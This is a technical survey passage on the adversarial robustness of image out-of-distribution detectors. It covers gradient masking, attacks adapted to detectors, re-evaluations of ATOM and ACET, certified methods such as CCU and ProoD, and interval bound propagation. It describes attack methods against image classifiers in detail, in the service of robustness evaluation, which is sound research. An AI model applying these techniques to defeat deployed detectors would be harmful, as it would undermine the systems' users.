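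A gradient-based attack can miss high-confidence points if it starts where the gradient is zero. For example, suppose a ten-class network has nine logits fixed at zero and the tenth equal to $\max(0, 1000(u - 0.505))$, where $u$ is a single colour value. For an outlier with $u = 0.500$ and a radius of 0.01, the confidence is 10% from $u = 0.490$ to $0.505$, then rises to 94% at $u = 0.510$. An attack that starts at 0.500 stays there because the gradient is zero, and so reports a maximum confidence of 10%. A random starting point in the ball would have a one-in-four chance of landing where the gradient is nonzero.

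Random starts can be nearly useless when an image has thousands of colour values. Suppose the neuron averages the changes to all 3072 values of a CIFAR image, each multiplied by $+1$ or $-1$, and becomes active when the average exceeds 0.005. An attacker who knows the signs can reach an average of 0.01. But random changes mostly cancel out, giving an average close to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. The threshold is 48 standard deviations away, so no realistic number of random restarts would reach it.

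Bitterwolf and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked their own certified networks. For the MNIST networks, most test outliers lay in regions where the gradient was exactly zero. The usual random start made things worse, because at a radius of 0.3 it often moved the image into such a region.

Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has other causes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that numerical rounding produced zero gradients in networks trained on voting data when the networks gave one class a probability of exactly 1. A modified attack loss overcame this problem. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in classifiers that were fully differentiable and had no numerical anomalies.

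### Attacks adapted to detectors

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for robustness tests in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it as advice to adapt the attack to the defence, use several different attacks and check that each has converged. AutoAttack, a popular suite for classifiers, covers part of this with two versions of an automatically tuned gradient attack (Auto-PGD), an attack that seeks the nearest decision boundary, and a gradient-free search. These attacks try to change the predicted class, so they need a new objective to test a detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues made Auto-PGD maximise the confidence instead.

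They also changed the starting points. For MNIST, one attack began by raising the contrast as far as the radius of 0.3 allowed, setting pixel values above 0.7 to 1 and lowering all others by 0.3, to a minimum of 0. In their experience, such images were more likely to have a usable gradient. Meinke and colleagues, who worked with colour photographs, used seven starting points for one of their attacks: the original with its contrast reduced as far as possible, three random points in the ball, and three copies of the original with a tiny amount of noise.

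A long step can carry the image off a slope and into a flat region, so both teams used a search that adjusts its step size. The size starts at 0.1, is halved whenever a step fails to raise the confidence, and is multiplied by 1.1 after each success. In the version by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the search also returns to the previous point after a failure.

Different networks tend to share some weak points, so Bitterwolf and colleagues restarted the search on each network from the worst images found for the same outliers on the other networks. This mattered most for CEDA, a close relative of outlier exposure that penalises the log-confidence on unperturbed outliers. Without the transferred images, CEDA looked much more robust than it was. Even with them, its AUC on attacked CIFAR-100 images was 31.9%, compared with 11.0% for outlier exposure. Since the two training objectives are so similar,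 some of that gap may still exist because the attack missed CEDA's worst images, not because CEDA is more robust.

Meinke and colleagues added Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image. It uses only the network's outputs, trying random changes and keeping those that raise the score. It can work where gradients are misleading, but it gets no guidance where the score is exactly constant. It also has trouble with randomised defences. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports that a simple random ensemble of gradient-masking models easily defeats such attacks.

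For each outlier, the evaluators keep the highest score that any of the attacks found. A certificate bounds how much the attacks may have missed. On ProoD, a detector with proved limits, the adversarial AUC was at most 1.4 points above the guaranteed AUC on each of the main outlier collections, so no attack could have done much better there. On uniform noise, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the adversarial AUC was 94.7% and the guaranteed AUC was 35.0%. The proof may be loose, but Meinke and colleagues suspect that the attack was failing. The high adversarial AUCs that almost all methods get on noise may be overstated for the same reason.

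### The re-attacks on ATOM and ACET

Chen and colleagues had published results for both ATOM and ACET. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, adversarial AUC averaged over six outlier collections at a radius of 8/255 was 88.9% for ATOM and 78.1% for their version of ACET. With CIFAR-100, it was 88.0% and 59.5%. Meinke and colleagues describe the published scores as near perfect, which overstates these averages, but their criticism does not depend on that description.

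The networks that Chen and colleagues had trained for a perturbation radius of 8/255 were attacked at 0.01, less than a third of that radius. The table gives the AUC before and after the attack.

| Normal data | Test outliers | ATOM: clean, attacked | ACET: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 93.7%, 14.4% | 91.2%, 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6%, 8.6% | 95.3%, 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN Classroom | 99.7%, 40.0% | 98.9%, 95.0% |
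| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 99.6%, 18.8% | 99.9%, 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.3%, 0.2% | 79.8%, 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.6%, 0.2% | 90.2%, 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN Classroom | 97.5%, 9.3% | 96.0%, 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 98.5%, 15.0% | 92.9%, 0.3% |

Three of the four networks had almost no robustness, but ACET on CIFAR-10 kept an AUC of 80.5% even on CIFAR-100 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues had separately trained an ACET network that scored a similar 74.5% on the same task, so this robustness may well be real, although neither network has a certificate.

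The smaller radius makes the result stronger. Every image within 0.01 of an outlier is also within 8/255 of it, so an attack that succeeds at 0.01 also succeeds at 8/255, and the new figures can be compared directly with the old ones. The published averages covered six collections, including SVHN. Since ATOM on CIFAR-100 has an AUC of at most 0.2% on SVHN, it could average no more than 83.4%, even with 100% on the other five. If the released network is the one that Chen and colleagues tested, the published 88.0% therefore exceeds the true worst-case average. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a ceiling of 84.8%, below the published 88.9%.

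The stronger attack also reversed the ranking on CIFAR-10. The published averages put ATOM almost 11 points ahead of ACET, but in the new tests ACET was far ahead on every collection. A weak attack therefore inflates some scores more than others, favouring the defence whose weaknesses are hardest to find, and a comparison under one fixed attack can rank defences incorrectly.

Another re-test shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran a 100-step gradient attack at 8/255 on ATOM, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, and got an AUC of 72.8% on attacked outliers. Meinke and colleagues got no more than 15% on any of their four outlier collections, at the much smaller radius. The test outliers differed between the two studies, and the trained networks may have too, but 72.8% is probably not close to the worst case.

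### Inconsistent retraining

The failures could have been specific to the released networks, so Meinke and colleagues retrained networks with both methods. They used the original code, but with their own architecture, a radius of 0.01 and OpenImages as the training outliers. The columns for released and retrained networks give the adversarial AUC at radius 0.01 on images from the other CIFAR dataset.

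| Method and normal data | Published average at 8/255 | Released network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 14.4% | 21.7% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 80.5% | 4.0% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 88.0% | 0.2% | 50.3% |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Between the two versions, ACET on CIFAR-10 lost nearly all its robustness, while ATOM on CIFAR-100 gained a good deal. However, the ATOM network classified only 68.3% of normal images correctly, compared with 77.3% for outlier exposure, and Meinke and colleagues think a more sophisticated attack might lower its AUC further. The training outliers, the radius and the network design all changed, so these results do not identify the cause. They do show that a good score for one trained network is weak evidence that another trained by the same method will be robust.

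Robustness also varied widely between collections. The retrained ACET network for CIFAR-10 had an adversarial AUC of 92.1% on iSUN, a set of small scene photographs, and 91.3% on a resized version of LSUN, another set of scenes. But its AUC was only 2.5% on cropped LSUN images, 3.4% on Places365, and 5.6% on new pictures from OpenImages, the source of its training outliers. Both iSUN and resized LSUN are among the six collections in the averages that Chen and colleagues published. An average over several collections can therefore be fairly high even when the detector fails almost completely on some of them.

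### Attacks on the wrong target

Some tests overstate robustness because they attack the classifier rather than the detector's own score. OSAD, a defence from 2020, adds denoising layers and an image-reconstruction task to adversarial training on normal images. Its original evaluation measured detection performance under attacks on the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated this test on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255 and obtained a detection AUC of 81.3%. When they attacked the detector's score instead, the AUC fell to 54.4%, close to chance. For their own defence, ATD, the corresponding figures were 91.8% and 83.7%.

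The difference arises because fooling the detector requires lowering the confidence score, and an attack on the class label is not designed to do that. For example, when an attack makes the classifier confidently label a picture of a dog as a truck, a detector that relies on confidence still correctly accepts the picture as in-distribution.

Attacking the full score is more complicated when a detector includes random or non-differentiable steps. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a product-defect detector that randomly shifts its input. The adaptive attack takes its gradient through every component and averages it over ten random shifts at each step. At 8/255, it lowered the AUC to 67.1% on MVTec-AD, a standard collection of industrial product photographs. On most measures, the detector scored 5 to 10 points lower under this attack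 than under an ordinary 20-step gradient attack. The ordinary attack was slightly stronger on another collection, VisA, which is a good reason to run both and keep the result that is worse for the detector on each image.

### Evidence behind the newer defences

Later papers test more carefully than the early ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATD's full score with 100 gradient steps from one random start, which lowered its AUC to 86.2%. They also tested ATD on outliers perturbed against seven other detectors, and its AUC stayed between 91.4% and 94.0%. The direct attack was stronger, which is a good sign because transferred attacks are often stronger when a model's gradients are masked. But each transferred image came from a single gradient step, which is a much weaker attack than starting a new full search from the worst points found on another network.

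Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested HALO with transferred images and with a version of Square Attack adapted to detection. They also varied the number of gradient steps and found that the damage levelled off at about 40, so more steps of the same attack would not help. The attack may still have been far from the maximum possible damage, because an attack stuck in a flat region levels off too.

Randomised defences need particular care to evaluate. ROSS relies on random noise, and Stoica and colleagues tested it with two gradient attacks adapted to detection. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that combines its internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. They found that the randomness and the ensembling severely masked its gradients. Standard adaptive attacks at 8/255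 lowered its measured accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

Independent re-attacks of this kind on detector defences published since 2022 seem to be rare. Most comparisons come from researchers proposing a competing method, as Meinke and colleagues were. That matters less when an attack succeeds, because anyone can measure how much the image was changed and recompute its score. Zhang and colleagues had to correct an earlier version of their report after a bug made the perturbations ten times too large. When an attack fails, there is no such image to check, and readers have to trust that the evaluators tried hard enough.

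The published scores for ATD, HALO and ROSS under attack may therefore be roughly right or far too high, and ATOM's history is a reason for caution. ATD's 86.2% is an upper bound on its worst-case AUC on the tested outliers. The worst case could be anywhere from zero to that figure, however many further attacks fail.

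## Guarantees of low confidence far from the training data

The earliest proofs about these detectors concern inputs far from all the training data, where almost every ordinary network becomes highly confident. Several changes to the network provably prevent this, but they give little protection against a photograph that an attacker has slightly altered.

### Why confidence rises with distance

For almost any input $x$, a ReLU network's confidence at $tx$ approaches 100% as the factor $t$ grows. Hein and colleagues proved this in the paper that introduced ACET.

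The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, every logit is an affine function of the input (a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant). The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and a network with $N$ neurons has at most $2^N$ such regions. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling preserve this structure.

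Now follow the ray $tx$ outward. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually reach one that extends to infinity and stay there. In that last region the logits are

$$f_k(tx) = t\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where the vectors $v_k$ and constants $a_k$ no longer change. Barring a tie, one class has the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$, so its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $t$. With ten classes, a lead of 9.1 over each of the others already means a confidence of 99.9%.

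A network with two classes and a single input value $u$ shows how this can happen despite outlier exposure. Let the difference between its two logits be

$$g(u) = 4\max(0,u) - 8\max(0,u-1) + 4.1\max(0,u-2),$$

so that the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|g(u)|})$. Suppose that normal inputs lie near $u = 1$ and the training outliers between 2 and 3. The confidence is 98% at $u = 1$, 50% at $u = 2$ and 52.5% at $u = 3$, which looks like a success. But beyond $u = 2$ the three slopes add up to 0.1 instead of 0. The confidence therefore climbs to 73% at $u = 12$ and 99.3% at $u = 52$.

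For negative $u$, all three neurons are off and the confidence stays at 50% no matter how far out $u$ goes. This is the exception the theorem allows, in which two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in the outermost region. Hein and colleagues thought it hardly imaginable in a normally trained network and left open how training could produce it. Meinke and colleagues later found something like it in the certified networks of Bitterwolf and colleagues. They started from CIFAR-100 images and moved outward in random directions. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested reached maximal confidence. Confidence stayed low in the certified networks because every neuron in the last hidden layer was off in all the distant regions they examined, though nothing guarantees that this holds in every direction.

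Dividing all logits by a constant after training, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't help, because the confidence still approaches 100% further along the ray. The theorem doesn't apply to some architectures. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker et al., 2023) points out that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation does not, because its scales are fixed by the training data. Bounded logits keep the confidence below 100%, but it may still be far above $1/K$.

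### Mixing in a density for outliers

Hein and colleagues also showed that the problem is not common to all classifiers. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the training points. All the bumps fade with distance, so the class probabilities become nearly uniform. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, used Gaussians to give an ordinary neural network the same property. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), computes the class probabilities as

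$$p(y\,|\,x) = \frac{p_f(y\,|\,x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Here $p_f(y|x)$ is the network's softmax output, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are estimated densities of normal inputs and outliers, and $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of outliers to normal inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The formula returns the network's own probabilities where $p_{\text{in}}$ is much larger than $p_{\text{out}}$, and about $1/K$ for every class where $p_{\text{out}}$ is much larger. The predicted class never changes, because the outlier term adds the same amount to each class.

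Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians:

$$p_{\text{in}}(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{D(x,\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\Big), \qquad p_{\text{out}}(x) = \sum_l \beta_l \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{D(x,\nu_l)^2}{2\theta_l^2}\Big).$$

The distance $D$ is a rescaled Euclidean distance that gives more weight to directions in which the training images vary little. Training fits the network and both mixtures together, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. It also keeps each outlier width $\theta_l$ at least twice as large as the largest normal width $\sigma_j$. A wide Gaussian fades more slowly than a narrow one, so far from the data the ratio $r(x) = p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$ approaches zero in every direction. Since the network's probability for a class is at most 1,

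$$\mathrm{Conf}(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1 + K\,r(x)/\lambda}{1 + r(x)/\lambda}.$$

This limit holds even if the network is 100% confident. For example, suppose there are ten classes and a single input value, and each density is one Gaussian centred at 0, with width $\sigma = 1$ for $p_{\text{in}}$ and $\theta = 2$ for $p_{\text{out}}$. The ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ is then $2\exp(-3x^2/8)$, and the limit falls from 70% at the centre to 38% at $x = 2$ and 10.4% at $x = 4$. With 3072 input values, the same widths would make $p_{\text{in}}$ larger than $p_{\text{out}}$ by a factor of $2^{3072}$ at the centre, so the mixture would leave the network's confidence there almost unchanged.

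Meinke and Hein chose Gaussians even though other models describe images much better. Neural density models such as variational autoencoders and normalising flows sometimes assign high densities to inputs far from their training data, and there is no direct way to limit this.

Their main theorem gives the distance at which the confidence is certain to be low. For a chosen tolerance $\delta$, the confidence at $z$ is at most $(1+\delta)/K$ if the distance from $z$ to the nearest training image $x^\ast$ is at least

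$$D(x^\ast,\mu) + D(\mu,\nu)\Big[\frac{2}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\Big] + \theta\sqrt{\frac{2}{\Delta}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{K-1}{\delta\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sum_j\alpha_j}{\beta}\Big)}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\theta^2}{\sigma^2}-1.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the centre and width of the normal Gaussian nearest to $z$, with the distance to each Gaussian measured in units of its width, and $\nu$, $\theta$ and $\beta$ belong to one of the outlier Gaussians. The published formula omits the factor 2 under the root, which the proof requires. The required distance grows as the two widths become more similar and becomes infinite when they are equal. In the one-dimensional example, with a training point at the centre and $\delta = 0.1$, the required distance is 3.72, and the confidence beyond it is at most 11%.

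A corollary extends the limit from single points to balls. For a ball of radius $R$ around $x_0$, measured with $D$, it replaces $r(x)$ in the confidence limit with

$$b(R) = \frac{\sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\big(-\max\{D(x_0,\mu_j)-R,\,0\}^2/2\sigma_j^2\big)}{\sum_l \beta_l \exp\!\big(-(D(x_0,\nu_l)+R)^2/2\theta_l^2\big)}.$$

The numerator is computed as if an attacker moved straight toward every normal centre, and the denominator as if the attacker moved straight away from every outlier centre. No single move does all of this, so the limit is valid but loose. In the example, a ball of radius 1 around $x_0 = 5$ has a certified limit of 15.1%, while the limit at its worst point, $x = 4$, is 10.4%. Since $b(R)$ grows with $R$, a simple search can find the largest radius for any desired limit. For a limit of 11% in the example, that radius is 0.70.

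### The test around uniform noise

Meinke and Hein tested the corollary on 200 images of uniform noise for each of five classification tasks. For each image, they computed the largest surrounding ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below $1.1/K$, which is 11% for $K = 10$ classes. Every image had such a ball. They then attacked CCU and nine other methods inside these balls, using 500 gradient steps from each of 50 random starting points. The table gives the AUC after the attack for four of these methods.

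| Normal data | Ordinary network | Outlier exposure | ACET | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 35.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.0% | 35.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

Without the attack, outlier exposure had an AUC of at least 97.6% on uniform noise in all five tasks. The balls are large, and some of the images the attack produced look quite different from the original noise, but none of the balls contained a training or test image.

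CCU's figures of 100% were measured under attack. Its guaranteed AUCs are slightly lower because CCU also gives some normal images low confidence. For example, 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images received a confidence below 11%. The guaranteed AUCs, which assume that the confidence reaches the certified limit in every ball, are 94.7% for CIFAR-10, 98.7% for CIFAR-100 and 99.9% for SVHN. On both CIFAR datasets, the guaranteed AUC is higher than the AUC most other methods achieved under attack, although ACET, which has no guarantee, did slightly better on CIFAR-10.

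The comparison favours CCU, since its own certificates determined the shape and size of the balls. CCU lost little accuracy on most tasks. Its classification error was 5.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.6% for the ordinary network, but on CIFAR-100 the error rose from 23.3% to 25.9%.

### Negative weights in the last layer

Meinke and colleagues obtained a similar result for ProoD without any Gaussians. ProoD adds to an ordinary classifier a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is normal. The final confidence is at most

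$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,q(x), \qquad q(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(x)}},$$

so it approaches $1/K$ wherever the discriminator's output $g(x)$ falls without limit. To make this happen far from the data, Meinke and colleagues require every weight in the discriminator's last layer to be negative:

$$g(x) = b - \sum_j c_j\,h_j(x), \qquad c_j > 0.$$

The $h_j(x)$ are the outputs of the ReLU neurons in the last hidden layer, so they are never negative. During training, each $c_j$ is the exponential of a freely adjustable number, which keeps it positive. Therefore $g(x)$ never exceeds the constant $b$.

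The proof uses the same ray as the overconfidence theorem. Once $tx$ is in its last region, each hidden output has the form $h_j(tx) = t s_j + e_j$. A negative slope $s_j$ would eventually make the output negative, which is impossible, so every slope is zero or positive. If at least one is positive, the sum grows in proportion to $t$, and $g(tx)$ falls toward minus infinity. ProoD therefore becomes less confident because of the same growth that makes an ordinary network more confident.

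The theorem requires at least one neuron in the last hidden layer to keep growing along the ray. A discriminator with one input value and one neuron, $g(u) = 3 - \max(0, u-2)$, shows why. With ten classes, the upper bound on the confidence is 95.7% at $u = 2$, 55% at $u = 5$ and 10.1% at $u = 12$. In the other direction, the neuron outputs zero and the bound stays at 95.7% however far the input moves, so the confidence can remain high. The constant $b$ still keeps it from approaching 100%.

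Meinke and colleagues searched for such exceptions in a trained discriminator. They started from random points on a sphere of radius 100 and took 20,000 gradient steps to raise $g$ while staying on the sphere. Then they moved out to a radius of 1,000 and took 20,000 more. In all 100 directions they found, $q$ fell to zero with increasing distance. Exceptions may still exist, but they are evidently not easy to find. The constraint had no noticeable effect on accuracy or detection.

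This theorem gives less information than CCU's because it describes only the limit, not the distance at which the confidence becomes low.

### Extra classes and uncertain weights

PreLoad, a method by Rashid and colleagues, adds a class for outliers, as ATOM does, but makes its logit grow faster than the others. An ordinary logit is $w_k \cdot G(x) + b_k$, where $G(x)$ is the list of features from the last hidden layer. The outlier logit is $w \cdot G(x)^2 + b$, where each feature is squared and every weight in $w$ is positive. Far from the data, the quadratic logit overtakes the linear ones, so PreLoad assigns almost every sufficiently distant input to the outlier class.

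Bayesian methods treat the weights as uncertain and average the predictions over many plausible values. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed a two-class network whose weights have a Gaussian distribution. Under a standard approximation, averaging divides the logit by a factor that depends on its uncertainty. Both the logit and its standard deviation grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio levels off. If only the last layer is uncertain, with mean weights $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the confidence far away is at most

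$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert m\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, the variance in the least uncertain direction. This limit is below 100% but not necessarily low. If $\lVert m\rVert = 2$, it is 96% for a smallest variance of 1 and 69% for a smallest variance of 16. Increasing the variance also makes the network less confident about normal inputs.

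*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same researchers, adds infinitely many ReLU features to the model. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Since the uncertainty grows faster than the logit, the confidence falls to its minimum. The extension works on an already trained Bayesian network and leaves its predictions near the data unchanged.

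### Images cannot be arbitrarily far away

All these limits describe inputs whose distance from the training data grows without bound, but the distance between images is bounded. Each of the 3072 values in a CIFAR image lies between 0 and 1, so no two valid images are more than $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ apart in Euclidean distance. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their theorem does not directly apply to images.

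They also scaled up uniform noise until a network was 99.9% confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1. A CIFAR-10-sized noise image almost always contains a value above 0.99 before scaling, so a factor of just over 1.01 already takes it outside the valid range. For ACET the median factor was 45.3, so training had pushed the overconfident regions further out without removing them.

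A similar problem occurs within the valid range. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled images to between 0 and 1, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. At a scaling factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to 1, so these are mostly saturated images that a camera would not normally produce. ACET was more than 95% confident on only 3.4% of its clipped images for CIFAR-10, but on 50.2% for SVHN. A guarantee that holds only in the limit at infinity rules out none of these cases. CCU's certificates apply at a specified distance, so they cover some valid images, such as the uniform noise in the test, which is far enough from the training data.

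That distance is not the one in which most later work measures attacks. Bitterwolf and colleagues converted CCU's certificates to the $l_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. A ball in CCU's distance $D$ is an ellipsoid in the space of images, while the $l_\infty$ ball is a cube. The certificate covers the cube only if the ellipsoid is large enough to contain it, which requires a radius of

$$R = \varepsilon\sqrt{d\,\lambda_{\max}(C^{-1})}.$$

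Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, and $\lambda_{\max}(C^{-1})$ is the largest eigenvalue of the inverse of $C$, the adjusted covariance matrix of the training images that defines $D$. CCU allows the smallest eigenvalue of $C$ to be a millionth of the largest. A change of a given Euclidean length can therefore be up to 1,000 times as large under $D$ in one direction as in another, and the conversion has to use the worst direction for the whole cube.

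The resulting radii were so large that the certificates became useless. Even around uniform noise, the upper bounds on CCU's confidence exceeded its highest confidence on any in-distribution test image, so the guaranteed AUC was 0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the failure on noise to the mismatch between the two threat models. Their attacks support this, since CCU kept an adversarial AUC of 100% on uniform noise for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

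The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Meinke and Hein trained a version of ACET on uniform noise with $l_\infty$ balls of radius 0.3 and attacked it inside CCU's ellipsoids. For CIFAR-10, the attack gave 64.5% of the noise images a higher confidence than the median normal image. Meinke and Hein attribute this to the small overlap between the balls and the ellipsoids.

### Far from the data and near an outlier

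For real photographs the difficulty is not just the choice of distance. A guarantee far from the data and a guarantee near an outlier are different statements:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathrm{Conf}(tx) = \frac{1}{K} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{z\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\mathrm{Conf}(z) \le c.$$

A guarantee of low confidence far from the training data does not limit confidence on valid images, and a guarantee within a ball around an input lets confidence approach 100% outside that ball, so neither implies the other. ProoD has both guarantees, but Meinke and colleagues prove them separately, and only the one far from the data depends on the negative weights.

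Even without an attacker, a detector can do well far from the training data and poorly on valid images, or the reverse. Rashid and colleagues compared methods trained on CIFAR-10, using noise images scaled by 10,000, noise images moved 10,000 units in a random direction, and six collections of valid images. The table gives the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The "density model" is a Gaussian mixture fitted to the features of an ordinary network, and the "plain extra class" has an unsquared logit.

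| Method | Scaled noise | Noise moved in a random direction | Valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 99.7% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Density model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Plain extra class | 20.0% | 40.0% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The density model performs perfectly far from the training data but accepts more than a third of the valid outliers. The plain extra class performs best on valid images but is unreliable far from the training data, where its averages and error bars are consistent with complete failure in one or two of the five training runs and no failure in the others. PreLoad does well on both, but its success on valid images comes from training on outliers, and its theorem does not cover those images.

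Under attack, CCU shows the same gap between noise and photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues perturbed outliers for CIFAR-10 by at most 0.01 per value, and CCU's AUC fell from 93.0% to 23.3% on CIFAR-100 images and from 97.1% to 14.8% on house numbers. For handwritten letters shown to an MNIST classifier and perturbed by at most 0.3, it fell from 92.9% to 3.1%, far below outlier exposure's. Because these attacks succeed, a tighter proof for the same networks would not help much. Meinke and colleagues explain that Gaussian mixtures are too simple to separate outliers from normal data when both are natural images. When $p_{\text{in}}$ is much larger than $p_{\text{out}}$ at a photograph of a chimpanzee, CCU returns the confidence of its ordinary network, which is no harder for an attacker to raise than it would be without CCU.

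## Bounding confidence around an outlier with interval arithmetic

Density models give no useful protection to photographs that resemble the normal data, so a certificate for those photographs has to come from the classifier. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that an attack can miss the worst image even for a small digit classifier. Within a ball of radius 0.1 around a picture of an eight, an attack with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts found no image that changed the prediction, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two.

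Exhaustive search is far too slow for large networks because the general problem is NP-hard. Interval bound propagation avoids the search by computing a certificate for the whole ball at once.

### Passing a box through the network

The method replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. For an $l_\infty$ ball around an image $x$, each colour value starts with the limits $x_i - \varepsilon$ and $x_i + \varepsilon$, cut off at 0 and 1. Together these intervals form a box. Each layer then turns the box it receives into a new one:

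$$\overline{x}^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_+\,\overline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_-\,\underline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\big), \qquad \underline{x}^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_+\,\underline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_-\,\overline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\big).$$

Here $\overline{x}^{(l)}$ and $\underline{x}^{(l)}$ are the upper and lower limits after layer $l$, $b$ is the layer's bias vector and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. The matrix $W_+$ keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, while $W_-$ does the same for the negative weights. A weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. The ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits keeps them valid. Convolutions are also weighted sums, so the same formulas apply to them.

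An example network has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$, and two classes whose logits differ by $2h_1 - 3h_2$. Its input is (0.5, 0.2), with a radius of 0.1.

| Quantity | Value at the input | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| $h_1$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $h_2$ | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
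| $2h_1 - 3h_2$ | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The upper limit on $h_1$ combines the highest $x_1$ with the lowest $x_2$, which gives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The upper limit on the logit difference combines the highest $h_1$ with the lowest $h_2$, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0 = 1.0. With two classes and a logit difference $g$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|g|})$. The confidence is therefore 0.50 at the input, and the certificate guarantees it stays below about 0.73 everywhere in the ball.

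The calculation needs about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network, because each box can also be described by its centre $\mu$ and its half-widths $r$. A layer's weighted sums turn these into $W\mu + b$ and $|W|\,r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. When Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, one pass over the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval limits and 8.5 seconds with seven-step adversarial training. An earlier certified method with tighter limits took two minutes.

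### Why the limit is loose

The true maximum in the example is lower than the certified one. Neither hidden neuron switches off inside the ball, so the logit difference there is exactly $1.5 - x_1 - 5x_2$. It is highest at (0.4, 0.1), where it equals 0.6 and the confidence is 0.65. No input reaches the interval limit of 1.0, because that would require both $h_1 = 0.5$, which happens only when $x_1 = 0.6$, and $h_2 = 0$, which happens only when $x_1 = 0.4$. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it bounds each neuron separately, without accounting for their shared inputs.

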